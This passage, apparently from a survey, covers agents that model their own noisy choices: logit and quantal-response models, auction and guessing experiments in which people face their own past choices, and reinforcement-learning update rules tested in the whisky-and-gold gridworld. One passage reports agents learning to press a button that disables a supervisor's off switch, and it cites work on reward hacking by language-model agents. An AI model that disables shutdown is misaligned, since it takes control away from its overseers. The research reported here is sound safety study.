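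The sophisticated person in this example wants to remove the 0 because she might pick it by accident, as a pharmacist might store two similar-looking drugs on different shelves. She never expects to want the 0, so her reason differs from temptation, which economists often use to explain commitment. For example, someone might lock away her cigarettes because she expects to want one later.

How much she would give up to remove an option depends on how easily she could confuse it with the others. She would give up 0.27 to remove an option worth 0, but only about 0.015 to remove one worth −5. The worse option is less worth removing because the logit rule assumes that errors become exponentially rarer as the loss from them grows. If she instead picked the wrong option a fixed 10% of the time, she should give up 0.1 to remove the 0 and 0.6 to remove the −5.

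Her decision to commit is noisy too. If removing the 0 is free and her precision is 1 at the first stage as well, she removes it only 57% of the time. Being able to remove it still raises her average payoff from 0.73 to 0.88. In Ke's model, commitment is a choice like any other, so it cannot eliminate mistakes completely.

### What a wrong view of one's own precision costs

Between the naive and the sophisticated person there are many who expect some mistakes but the wrong number. Let λ̂ be the precision that an agent attributes to its own later choice. It then thinks that the choice between 1 and 0 is worth

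1 / (1 + exp(−λ̂))

Suppose the agent's true precision in the later choice is 1, but it makes no errors when deciding whether to keep that choice. It will reject the sure 0.8 if the expression above is greater than 0.8, which happens when exp(−λ̂) < 1/4, or λ̂ > log 4 ≈ 1.39. The later choice is really worth about 0.73, so the agent loses about 0.07 by rejecting the sure 0.8.

An error in λ̂ causes a loss only if it reverses the ranking of two options, so the loss appears all at once. An agent with a λ̂ of 0, which expects to pick at random, takes the sure 0.8 and loses nothing, as does an agent with a λ̂ of 1.3. An agent with a λ̂ of 1.4 loses the full 0.07, and so does one that thinks it is infallible.

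Whether overconfidence or underconfidence does harm depends on the sure amount. If the sure amount is 0.7, the agent should keep the later choice, so overconfidence is harmless. Underconfidence lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.03 if λ̂ is below log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the agent then takes the sure amount. For any sure amount s between one half and 1, the agent switches between the two options at λ̂ = log(s/(1 − s)). An experimenter could use this formula to measure λ̂. If all the noise is mistakes, someone who is indifferent between the later choice and a sure 0.9 thinks her precision is log 9, or about 2.2.

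If an agent faces many offers, and the sure amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it chooses wrongly only when that amount lies between the true value of the later choice and the value it expects. Its average loss is half the square of the gap between those two values, so small errors in self-knowledge lead to very small losses. The average loss is 0.0007 with a λ̂ of 1.2 instead of 1, 0.011 with a λ̂ of 2, and 0.036 for a fully naive agent.

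Misjudging her own precision lowers a person's average payoff less if she is also noisy when deciding whether to keep the later choice. In the table of three values, the naive person keeps the later choice 55% of the time and the sophisticated one 48% of the time, but their average payoffs differ by only 0.005. A person who wrongly expects to choose at random does slightly better than both, earning 0.771 on average. She thinks the later choice is worth 0.5 and keeps it only 43% of the time. Her pessimism exaggerates the advantage of the sure amount, which partly offsets her noise.

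Overconfidence can also help, and by much more. Suppose a task has ten steps. At each step, the agent chooses between a right action and a wrong one. A wrong action ends the task with a payoff of 0, and completing all ten steps gives a payoff of 1. The agent's precision is 3.

At the last step, the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, so the agent picks it 95% of the time. A sophisticated agent knows this, so at the ninth step it values the right action at only 0.95. The smaller gap makes an error slightly more likely there. Repeating this calculation back to the first step gives the right action there a value of only 0.38, because later mistakes could still ruin the task. The agent picks it 76% of the time and completes the task 28% of the time. A naive agent expects no later mistakes, so it values the right action at 1 at every step. It gets each step right 95% of the time and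 completes the task 62% of the time.

When deciding whether to start, the naive agent would mistakenly turn down a sure 0.9 for a task that will yield it 0.62 on average. The sophisticated agent chooses correctly given how it will behave, but its accurate forecast also makes it more careless at each step. An agent could avoid both problems by using a realistic λ̂ to choose its tasks, then acting as if every step mattered in full once it has started.

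The size of this effect depends on how much the error rate changes with the stakes. If each step had a fixed 5% chance of error, both agents would complete the task about 60% of the time, and predicting one's own mistakes would help only in deciding whether to start. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little evidence that people make fewer errors when all the payoffs are larger, so in people the effect may be much weaker than the logit rule predicts.

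## Experiments in which people face their own past choices

Experimenters can test what people know about their own choices by having them play a game, then play it again against a computer that repeats what they did. Players either see their earlier choices on the screen or have to work out what they chose less than an hour before, so they no longer have to guess what a stranger will do. If they still respond badly, wrong beliefs about other people cannot be the reason.

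### An auction against a copy of oneself

*Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner’s Curse?* (Ivanov, Levin and Niederle, 2010) used an auction with two bidders. Each bidder privately sees a signal that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. The object is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player bids exactly his own signal. Bidding less never saves money, because the other player's bid sets the price, and it can make a player lose an object worth more than its price. Bidding more helps only if the other player might bid below his signal. Otherwise, the price in any extra auction the player wins is at least as high as both signals.

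In laboratory auctions of this kind people often bid too much and lose money, which economists call the winner's curse. Two theories trace it to wrong beliefs. In a cursed equilibrium, bidders know how often others make each bid but underestimate how closely those bids follow signals. In the level-k model, a level-1 bidder thinks the other player bids at random. A level-1 or fully cursed bidder with signal x therefore learns nothing from winning, and bids the average value of the higher signal given her own:

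(x² + x + 110) / 22

She bids 5.55 when her signal is 3. If the other player follows the same formula, she outbids him only when his signal is below 3. The object is then worth 3, and she pays at least 5.

Every subject in the experiment bid 11 times, once with each signal, against random opponents and without feedback. Ivanov and colleagues then announced a second phase against a computer. The computer drew its own signal and made whatever bid the subject had made with that signal in the first phase. One group of 62 students had to remember their earlier bids, while another 46 saw them on the screen.

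A subject who had followed the formula would now face a computer that overbids in the same way. If she again bid 5.55 with a signal of 3, she would lose an average of 0.69 points, each worth 50 cents, while bidding 3 would lose nothing. If wrong beliefs about other people had caused her overbidding, she should now bid less.

Most overbidders kept overbidding in the second phase. In the group that relied on memory, 25 of the 62 students were overbidders in the first phase, meaning that most of their bids were above their signal but no higher than 10. In the second phase, 14 of them were still overbidders and only six had switched to mostly bidding their signal or less. Among the students who could see their earlier bids, 10 of 18 overbidders remained overbidders and four switched to bidding less than their signal. The median bids of those who remained overbidders did not fall. Only 23% of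 their second-phase bids were best responses in the memory group and 15% in the other group, and they gave up an average of 5.6 and 6.6 points respectively, or about $3.

Ivanov and colleagues also ran a version in which nobody could bid below their signal. Under this rule, overbidding can never do better than bidding the signal, whatever a player believes about the other player. Yet the average overbid was almost the same as in the other groups.

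They concluded that the results cast serious doubt on explanations based on beliefs, but allowed for some exceptions. People might follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding the average value given their own signal, whoever the opponent is. They might fail to see the link between bids and signals even when the bids are their own. Or they might understand how the opponent bids but not what winning implies about the object's value.

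This last possibility matters most for whether people know their own behaviour. A subject with all 11 of her earlier bids in front of her knows exactly how the computer will bid. To use that knowledge, she has to imagine winning with a particular bid, work out which signals the computer could then have had, and revise her estimate of the object's value. She could fail at this even if she knew her own behaviour perfectly. In a later experiment, Koch and Penczynski found that this kind of conditional reasoning matters at least as much for the winner's curse as forming beliefs does.

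### Why a noisy bidder might change little

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on “Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?”*, replied that Ivanov and colleagues had misused theoretical arguments and that belief-based models are compatible with some of their observations. They objected that the second phase is a decision problem for one person. Level-k theory describes what people expect of other people, so it makes no prediction about a computer whose behaviour they know. They also criticised how Ivanov and colleagues sorted subjects into types. Using a broader definition of an overbidder, they found that overbidders clearly overbid at only four of the 11 signals in the second phase.

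The broader definition weakens the claim that overbidding persisted. The objection about level-k theory is less serious, because belief-based explanations assume that people respond well to whatever they believe. People should therefore also respond well to an opponent whose bids they can see. If they don't, their mistakes must have a cause other than their beliefs about strangers.

In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) question the assumption that people respond perfectly. They point out that overbidding often costs little or nothing. The table shows the expected profit of a bidder whose signal is 3, against an opponent who bids his signal and against one who follows the formula above.

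| Her bid | Opponent bids his signal | Opponent follows the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5.55 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0.55 | −1.27 |

If a bidder's opponent bids his signal, all her bids of 3 or more earn the same profit. Even a bid of a million is safe, because she pays only his signal, which is never more than the object is worth. A logit chooser, however precise, gives equal probabilities to options with equal payoffs, so she will often overbid against such an opponent.

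In the second phase, someone who bid her signals in the first phase faces a computer that does the same. She has no reason to avoid higher bids, so quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts that her bids will tend to rise. Someone who bid wildly in the first phase probably has a low precision λ, and QRE predicts that she will keep bidding wildly. Over a whole group, the predicted change in bids is small and may even be an increase.

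However, flat payoffs cannot fully explain why people fail to correct their bids. Against an opponent who overbids, payoffs are flat only for bids too low to win. A subject who follows the formula in both phases gives up about 3 points, or $1.50, in the second phase, and 96% of that loss comes from signals of 5 or less. She therefore has almost no reason to correct her bids except when her signal is low. The model can explain why people fail to correct their bids at low signals only if they respond weakly to such losses.

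### Predicting the second phase from the first

Camerer and colleagues ran the auction again with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology. In the second phase, the students saw their earlier bids. They overbid much less than the participants in the 2010 experiment, and only 12 of their 1,012 bids were above 10. Their median bid was 5.1 in the first phase and 6.0 in the second, so they too did not generally correct their bids downward.

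The main model was heterogeneous QRE, in which people differ in precision but judge others correctly. Camerer and colleagues estimated and tested it in these steps:

1. They calculated the average profit from every possible bid against all the bids that subjects made in the first phase.
2. For each subject, they found the λ that best fit her 11 bids, given those profits.
3. They recalculated the profits for the second phase, using the subject's own earlier bids as the opponent's.
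4. They kept her λ the same and predicted her new bids with the logit rule.

The prediction therefore uses no data from the second phase. Like the observed bids, the median predicted bids were fairly flat at low signals and rose with the signal at higher ones. They did not fall between the phases, but they were too high at some of the higher signals.

The table shows how well the models fit the first phase when precision is the same for everyone and when it varies. The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. Random bidding scores 1799, and the best possible score is 914.5.

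| Beliefs about the other bidder | One λ for everyone | A separate λ for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (QRE) | 1447.8 | 1317.6 |
| Partly cursed | 1440.4 | 1289.7 |
| Level-k | 1346.3 | 1280.9 |

Every version fits better with separate precisions. Allowing for wrong beliefs also improves the fit. With a single λ, the level-k version adds only one parameter to ordinary QRE and gains 101 points over it. The data therefore support both noise and misjudgement of others, but rarely show which matters more for a given person. For 31 of the 46 subjects, none of the three models with separate precisions fit significantly better than both of the others.

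Camerer and colleagues also compared the second-phase predictions of heterogeneous QRE with those of a model in which everyone responds almost perfectly (λ = 70) to her own earlier bids. The heterogeneous QRE predictions were far better for 36 subjects. For the other ten, the predictions of the model with λ = 70 were about as good or slightly better.

This comparison shows that most people did not respond perfectly to their own bids, but it is weaker evidence of how well QRE predicts individuals. A model with a λ of 70 is easy to beat because it gives almost no probability to any clear mistake. For the 36 subjects, the log-likelihoods of the QRE predictions ranged from −28 to −63. Assuming that subjects bid at random would have scored −39, so the worst QRE predictions were less accurate than that.

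Camerer and colleagues then applied the same method to the 108 subjects from 2010 who had been free to bid any amount. Of these, 27% had bid 100 or more at least once for an object worth at most 10, and about 2% of all bids were exactly 1,000,000. When Camerer and colleagues fitted a single λ to everyone, the estimate was zero, an extreme case of the problem described earlier, where the noisiest people dominate an estimate for a mixed population. With a separate λ for each subject, the median was 1.30, compared with 5.12 in the new experiment. The second-phase predictions beat the nearly perfect model for 93 of the 108 subjects.

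Both sides therefore agree that most people do not best respond to their own bids, but they disagree about why. In heterogeneous QRE, subjects calculate the profit from each bid correctly and then choose with noise. In the account that Ivanov and colleagues leave open, subjects miscalculate because they overlook what winning implies. Both accounts predict little change between the phases, and a low estimate of λ could partly reflect miscalculation rather than noise. Estimates from the partly cursed version give this some support. The 2010 subjects put an estimated weight of 0.5 on the mistaken idea that bids are unrelated to signals, compared with 0.2 for the later subjects.

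Camerer and colleagues consider this auction a poor tool for comparing theories of belief, but a useful one for comparing perfect and noisy responses. It is also a poor test of self-knowledge, because people struggle to find a best response even when they can see their own past choices.

### Repeating and answering one's own guesses

In *Who is Strategic?*, Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) used two-player games in which the best response is easy to calculate. Each player guesses a number within a permitted range, trying to get as close as possible to the other's guess multiplied by a personal target. In one game, the first player can guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 0.5, while the second can guess from 100 to 500 and has a target of 1.5.

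If the first player thinks the second player guesses at random, she expects his guess to average 300 and guesses 150, which is the level-1 choice. If she expects him to make his own level-1 choice, she reasons that he would like to guess 750 but is limited to 500, so she guesses 250. In the Nash equilibrium, she guesses 100 and he guesses 150.

In the first phase, 150 Stanford students played 20 such games without feedback. Fragiadakis and colleagues checked whether each student's guesses matched any of six known rules, including Nash equilibrium and levels 1 to 3. They classified a student if at least eight of her 20 guesses came within half a unit of what one rule prescribed. Only 30% of the students met this threshold.

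An unclassified student might be choosing haphazardly or following a rule that nobody had thought of. To find out which, Fragiadakis and colleagues gave the students a surprise task. On average, students saw each game again about 45 minutes after first playing it. One group of 63 had to repeat their earlier guesses. Another group of 76 took the other player's role and had to best respond to their own earlier guesses, which they could not see. In the example, a student who first guessed 150 should guess 150 again in the repeating task and 1.5 × 150 = 225 in the responding task.

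| Result in the second phase | Classified | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated at least 8 of 20 guesses | 72% | 40% |
| Share of all guesses repeated | 58% | 36% |
| Best responded to at least 8 of 20 guesses | 81% | 20% |
| Share of all guesses best responded to | 57% | 27% |

In one control group, 10 students saw their earlier guesses while responding to them. In another, 20 students first responded to random guesses shown by a computer, and later tried to repeat their own answers without seeing the computer's guesses again. The two groups made 600 responses to a visible guess, and about 99% were within half a unit of the correct answer. Inability to do the arithmetic therefore does not explain why the students who were not classified failed at the responding task.

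Students in the control group, who had responded to random guesses, remembered an average of 3.9 of their 20 answers, and nobody remembered more than seven. Students in the main repeating task averaged 8.5, probably because those who had used a rule could apply it to the same game again and get the same number, not because they had better memories. In the control group, the right answer had depended on a random number that was no longer on the screen.

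The classified students found it no harder to best respond to their guesses than to repeat them. They seem to have known how they reached their guesses and to have been able to use that reasoning, even though none had expected the task. Different people did the two tasks, and the groups were small, with 18 classified students repeating their guesses and 26 responding to them.

Unclassified students did much worse when they had to respond than when they had to repeat. Fragiadakis and colleagues suggest that some of them used rules of thumb that ignored the other player. Such a student can apply her rule again but may not realise that her earlier guess now determines the right answer. In 19 of the 20 games, one unclassified student multiplied the midpoint of her own range by her own target, which took no account of the other player's range or target.

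A logit model would treat much of one student's behaviour as noise, because her guesses do not follow the model's calculated payoffs. Yet she was one of 18 unclassified students who could repeat at least eight of their guesses. An estimate of λ can therefore treat choices as random when they follow a rule that the researcher has not identified, even if the person following it could predict her own choices quite well.

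Real noise should be hard to reproduce, and the data also contain some evidence of this. Classified students reproduced 73% of their guesses that had matched a known rule, but only 23% of those that had not.

### Knowing a past choice and knowing one's own noise

Someone who faces her own past choices may forget them or fail to reconstruct the rule she followed. She may also misjudge how noisily she followed it, or be unable to work out the best response. The table shows which of these difficulties each task involves.

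| Task in the second phase | Earlier choices visible | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Bid against one's own bids | Yes | Computing a best response |
| Bid against one's own bids | No | Recall or reconstruction, and computing a best response |
| Respond to one's own guesses | Yes | Computing a best response |
| Respond to one's own guesses | No | Recall or reconstruction, and seeing that the earlier guess matters |
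| Repeat one's own guesses | No | Recall or reconstruction |
| Repeat answers to random guesses | No | Recall |

When people can see their earlier choices, the only remaining difficulty is working out the best response to them. Students almost always found it in the guessing games, where they had to multiply one visible number by another. In the auction, they had to respond to 11 bids without knowing which one they would face, and work out what winning against each would imply. The failure to correct bids in the auction is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand themselves.

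Neither experiment isolates whether people know how noisy their own choices are. In the second phase, the computer repeats one choice the person made earlier, rather than drawing a new one from the probabilities with which she might have acted. If she can see the earlier choice, she does not need to know her error rate to predict what the computer will do.

Her error rate does matter when she cannot see her earlier choice, but counting exact matches does not measure whether she knows that rate. Suppose a student guessed haphazardly between 100 and 500 and knows she did. If she has to repeat that guess, her best answer is 300, which misses by 100 on average. Picking another number at random from the same range would miss by 133 on average. If she answers 300, she will almost never match her earlier guess and will be counted as failing, although she understood her own noise and made the best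 use of that knowledge.

Fragiadakis and colleagues also measured how far students were from the right answer. In the responding task, unclassified students missed by an average of 98 units. They would have missed by 114 if they had remembered only that they avoided clearly bad guesses, and had responded to one of the remaining guesses at random. But someone who knew her own noise would not respond to a random guess, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the students made good use of what they knew about themselves.

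No subject in either experiment was asked to forecast her own choice probabilities. Such a forecast could not have been checked in the auction anyway, because each subject bid only once with each signal in the first phase. Other experiments offer only indirect evidence that people are aware of their own errors. Zhu and colleagues found that people were less certain in more complex games, but a person can feel less sure in harder games and still underestimate her errors in all of them. *Noisy Foresight* inferred from people's choices what mistakes they expected to make.

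In a direct test, the experimenter would give people the same problem many times, mixed in with other problems, and record how often they chose each option. The experimenter would then ask them to estimate those frequencies and pay them for accuracy. The experimenter could also check whether these estimates are consistent with how much people would pay to remove an option.

Fragiadakis and colleagues propose a related test for people who randomise on purpose. They would give subjects a randomising device, let them decide how to use it in a game such as matching pennies, and later ask them to randomise in the same way again. This would show whether people can reproduce probabilities they chose deliberately. It is harder for people to know how often they make mistakes, because they don't choose their error rate and, without feedback, may never learn which of their choices were mistakes.

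## How an artificial agent can account for its own randomness

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which actions to take. While it learns, it usually tries some actions at random, because otherwise it might never find the best one. The value of an action depends on how the agent will behave later, including its random choices. Learning algorithms calculate this value under different assumptions about later behaviour, and three common assumptions correspond to the naive, sophisticated and taste-shock values of a set of options.

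### Three update rules

Many of these algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (target − Q(s, a))

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The target is the reward r that the agent has just received plus the value of the state s′ it has reached, discounted by a factor γ. The algorithms differ in how they calculate the value of s′. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to the earlier example, in which the agent will choose between 1 and 0 by the logit rule with a precision of 1.

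| Algorithm | Target | Value of the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) | 1 (naive) |
| SARSA | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | 0.73 on average (sophisticated) |
| Maximum-entropy learning | r + γ (1/λ) log Σ_b exp(λQ(s′, b)) | 1.31 (taste shocks) |

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state s′, whatever the agent does there. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually chooses next. Some of these actions are random, so over many updates the target averages to the value of the policy the agent follows. Maximum-entropy methods use the soft value, which adds a bonus for choosing randomly.

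A SARSA agent accounts for its own errors without having to forecast their rate, because they are part of the experience from which it learns its values. If the agent chooses by the logit rule and its values converge, they equal the values in a single-player agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE).

### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning. An agent has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

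Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest estimate on 90% of its steps and picks one of the four directions at random on the other 10%. It then moves in each wrong direction 2.5% of the time. The table compares three routes. The last column includes random steps towards or over the cliff but ignores other random steps, which only waste a move or two.

| Route | Cost without exploration | Average cost with 10% exploration |
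|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 47 |
| One row further back | 15 | 19 |
| Two rows further back | 17 | 20 |

Q-learning values the edge route at −13, as if the agent would never slip, so the agent keeps walking along the edge and falls about once in every three trips. SARSA's values include the penalty for these falls, so the agent learns to walk further from the edge. Moving one row back adds two steps, which is worthwhile once the agent explores on more than about 0.8% of its steps.

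A maximum-entropy agent can fail differently here, because choosing among four equally good moves earns it a bonus of (log 4)/λ. At λ = 1 the bonus is about 1.39, which is more than the penalty for a step. Without discounting, the agent therefore scores higher on its own objective by wandering around the upper rows forever than by reaching the goal. The designer has to raise λ until the bonus no longer outweighs the step penalty.

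### A drink that makes the agent random

In cliff walking, the agent's actions don't affect its exploration rate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces an environment called whisky and gold, in which one action changes that rate. The agent walks through a grid to reach a piece of gold, which gives a reward of 50, and loses 1 for each step. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate from 20% to 90% of steps, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

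"AI Safety Gridworlds" tests two versions of Rainbow, an algorithm that stores its value estimates in a neural network. The version with the Q-learning update drank the whisky and got less reward, while the version with the SARSA update learned to walk around it. Q-learning values being drunk as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold, so the whisky seems to add 5 points without any later loss. The agent repeatedly experiences the drunken wandering, but the Q-learning target uses the maximum value over next actions, which leaves the wandering out of the estimate.

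Leike and colleagues also found that the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky if its target included the rewards from three real steps before applying the maximum. Those steps reflected the agent's actual behaviour, which was enough to correct the estimate. They used one-step targets in the main experiment to keep the two update rules distinct.

Their explanation was that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns about the best policy whatever the agent does, while SARSA is on-policy and learns about the policy the agent follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is incomplete. When something changes an action between the agent's decision and its execution, SARSA can use either the action the policy selected or the one the agent carried out, and both versions are on-policy.

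Langlois and Everitt proved that the version of SARSA using selected actions learns the same values as Q-learning, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. These values are correct for a world in which nothing interferes with the agent's actions. The version using executed actions learns the true values of the agent's actual behaviour, if its values converge. In a smaller whisky and gold grid, agents trained with Q-learning or the selected-action version drank the whisky, while those trained with the executed-action version did not. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, also avoided the whisky.

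One drawback of accounting for changes to its later actions is that an agent may also learn to prevent a supervisor from stopping it. In another environment, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. The two algorithms that avoided the whisky learned to press the button, and the two that drank it did not. Each algorithm either accounts for interference with its actions or ignores it, whether the interference comes from whisky or from a supervisor.

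Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record. If the designer records the actions the agent selected while drunk, its random movements look like a property of the world, and Q-learning will also learn to avoid the whisky. The designer can still record executed actions when a supervisor intervenes, so that the agent ignores the off switch. This approach requires the interference to depend only on the current state and the selected action.

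### Language models in the same grid

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) later tested language models on the whisky problem. An item on the direct route was worth 5 and made 90% of later actions random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had to write out all their moves in advance. With a fixed prompt, both models took the item and typically earned a total of 1, while the detour earned 44. When they could review the rewards from three attempts and rewrite their own instructions, both learned to take the detour after one round.

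The prompt did not mention the randomisation, so the models with a fixed prompt could not foresee it. Their failure is not evidence that they misjudge themselves. The models that reviewed their rewards succeeded as SARSA did, by learning from what followed the drink.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the original environments as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards. They describe whisky and gold as nearly solved, with average scores between 43.8 and 47.9. GPT-5-mini had the highest average, which is above the 44 that the detour earns in Gallego's version, so this model probably drank the whisky quite often. If 90% of its later moves had been random, some of its scores should have been very low, but their standard deviation was only 3 or 4 points. The whisky may not have randomised the model's actions in this test. If it didn't,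 a high score doesn't show that a model had foresight.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An agent that learns from its own behaviour changes that behaviour as it learns. Its values can stop changing only when they lead to a policy that produces those same values. This is a fixed point, as in quantal response equilibrium (QRE), except that the agent's beliefs are about itself. If the task has a known last step, one can find the fixed point by working backwards from it. Otherwise, there may be several fixed points.

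Suppose an agent chooses every day between doing a job properly, which earns 0.3 and keeps the job, and botching it, which earns nothing and loses the job for good. The agent follows the logit rule with λ = 1, and its discount factor γ is 0.95. If it expects to botch the job 28% of the time, it expects to lose the job soon, so doing it properly today is worth only 0.96. At that value, the agent botches the job 28% of the time, as it expected. If it expects to botch the job only 0.4% of the time, doing it properly is worth 5.61, and the agent botches it 0.4% of the time, again as it expected.

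Both forecasts are correct, although the agent has the same precision and the same job in each case. A SARSA agent that starts with low estimates will settle at the first fixed point, and one that starts with high estimates will settle at the second. A third fixed point lies between them, with an error rate of 7%, but the agent moves away from it after any small disturbance. An accurate self-model is therefore not always beneficial. As in the earlier ten-step task, this result depends on the agent making fewer errors when more is at stake.

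There may also be no fixed point. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the environment replaces an action only if the policy selects it with certainty. In a similar problem, an agent can each day stop for a payoff of 1, quit for 0, or continue, which pays 0.5 and lets it choose again the next day. A payoff is worth 90% as much if it comes a day later. A fault turns "continue" into "quit" whenever the policy is certain to continue.

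If the agent's policy is to stop, continuing today and stopping tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so it should continue. But if its policy is always to continue, the fault will make it quit tomorrow, so continuing today is worth only 0.5 and it should stop. Randomizing between continuing and stopping does not help, because the fault then never occurs and continuing is better than stopping. An agent that follows the logit rule avoids this problem because it never continues with certainty. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, as it does for QRE.

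### An agent that learns to predict itself

Unlike the agents described so far, Self-AIXI has a separate model of itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and plans ahead perfectly.

Self-AIXI replaces planning with prediction. It keeps one weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and another of possible policies, ζ. After each of its own actions, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the policies that predicted the action best. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the world follows ξ and its own later actions follow ζ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the agent's record shows its policy improving over time, so ζ can come to predict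 further improvements.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes an agent that chooses by softmax instead of always taking the best action. If such an agent predicted itself perfectly, its choice probabilities would match its forecast, which is the condition for a one-player agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE).

Bayesian learning leads to correct predictions only if the learner gives the truth some weight from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. For Self-AIXI, this means that the mixture ζ must include the agent's own policy. But that policy is defined in terms of ζ, so it is usually more complicated than any policy in ζ. For example, if ζ contains only computable policies, the policy of an agent that uses the whole mixture may not be computable, in which case ζ would not include it.

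Self-prediction can also be contradictory. Suppose a program checks whether its probability of choosing Left is above one half, then chooses Right if the answer is yes and Left if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program chooses Left half the time, which puts the probability exactly at the threshold, where a random answer is allowed.

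*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that such oracles exist for programs that choose from any finite list of actions. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where a point may have many permitted responses, as the oracle does at the threshold. The paper then considers the class of all policies that a randomising program with access to the oracle can compute. This class contains a mixture ζ that gives weight to every policy in it, and also contains a Self-AIXI agent built from ζ. The result also holds when the environments have access to the oracle.

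The agent therefore has a grain of truth about itself. In principle, a program could approximate some of these oracles with guesses that eventually get arbitrarily close to the right answers, but nobody could tell when they were close enough. The theorem also does not show that Self-AIXI eventually behaves well. Catt and colleagues had argued that its behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues note that this argument needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

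An agent can test its self-model only in situations it enters. Suppose Self-AIXI wrongly predicts that it would give up halfway through a hard task. It then never starts the task, so it never finds out that it would have finished.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) get around this by having their version of Self-AIXI explore, picking an action uniformly at random on a small fraction of steps. Every short sequence of actions then has some minimum probability, so the agent eventually drops any wrong prediction about what would follow. They prove that, under a grain-of-truth assumption, the agent's expected reward will, with probability 1, eventually stay within some margin of the best possible. The margin depends on the exploration rate.

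It is hard to tell from the proof how long this takes. If an agent has two actions and explores on 10% of its steps, it takes each action at least 5% of the time. A particular sequence of five actions could then have a probability as low as 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

Kim and Lee also study an agent called AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling the world or its own policy. When γ is 0.99 and total reward runs from 0 to 1, their theorem guarantees a margin of 0.1 only if AIQI explores on at most one step in 10,000. Exploration this rare hardly lowers the value of any policy. The self-model in these theorems therefore matters mostly for predicting the agent's own deliberate choices, and much less for accounting for its random ones.

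### Noise that a designer can switch off

The designer of an artificial agent can often choose how much it explores, whereas people cannot choose their error rate. Leike and colleagues, for example, reduced Rainbow's exploration from 100% of steps to 1% during training in most of their environments. If the designer turns exploration off once training ends, a forecast based on the training period is too pessimistic. In the cliff example, an agent that learned to walk one row back would lose 15 points per trip when it could now safely lose only 13. Q-learning's values are then correct, although an agent that uses them falls more often during training.

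When a program picks actions by softmax, its designer sets the sampling temperature. The program can compute its own choice probabilities from its scores and the temperature, whereas a person has to estimate theirs from memory. The temperature describes how strongly the program's choices respond to its scores, but how strongly they respond to real payoffs also depends on how accurate the scores are.

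Inaccurate payoff estimates cause mistakes even when the agent never acts at random. In the choice between 1 and 0, suppose the agent's estimate of each payoff contains an independent double exponential error that averages zero, with the spread that corresponds to a precision of 1. An agent that always picks the higher estimate then earns 0.73 on average, rather than the 1 it could have earned, but the higher estimate averages 1.31. A Q-learning target based on these estimates therefore equals the soft value on average, even though the noise is all estimation error.

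A common remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one to pick the best action in the next state and the other to value that action. If their errors are independent, the target averages 0.73, which is the sophisticated value. Both sets usually learn from the same experience, so their errors are related and the correction is only partial. The Rainbow agent that drank the whisky already used this kind of update. The update corrects for errors in the estimates but still assumes that the agent will act on them without exploring.

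An agent cannot learn the size of its estimation errors from its settings. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, GPT-5-mini had to walk around a pool of lava. It reached the goal safely in one episode, but in another it miscounted its column, concluded that it was below a safe gap, and stepped into the lava. Knowing its sampling temperature would not have helped the model detect this mistake. To find out how often it makes such errors, an agent has to compare its past judgements with what happened afterwards, as a person does.

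## What language models can say about their own choice probabilities

Experimenters can ask a language model how often it would choose an action and check the answer by running the same prompt many times. They can rarely do this with people, who remember their earlier choices. The check works only if the experimenters know where the randomness in the model's choices comes from.

### How a model's choices become random

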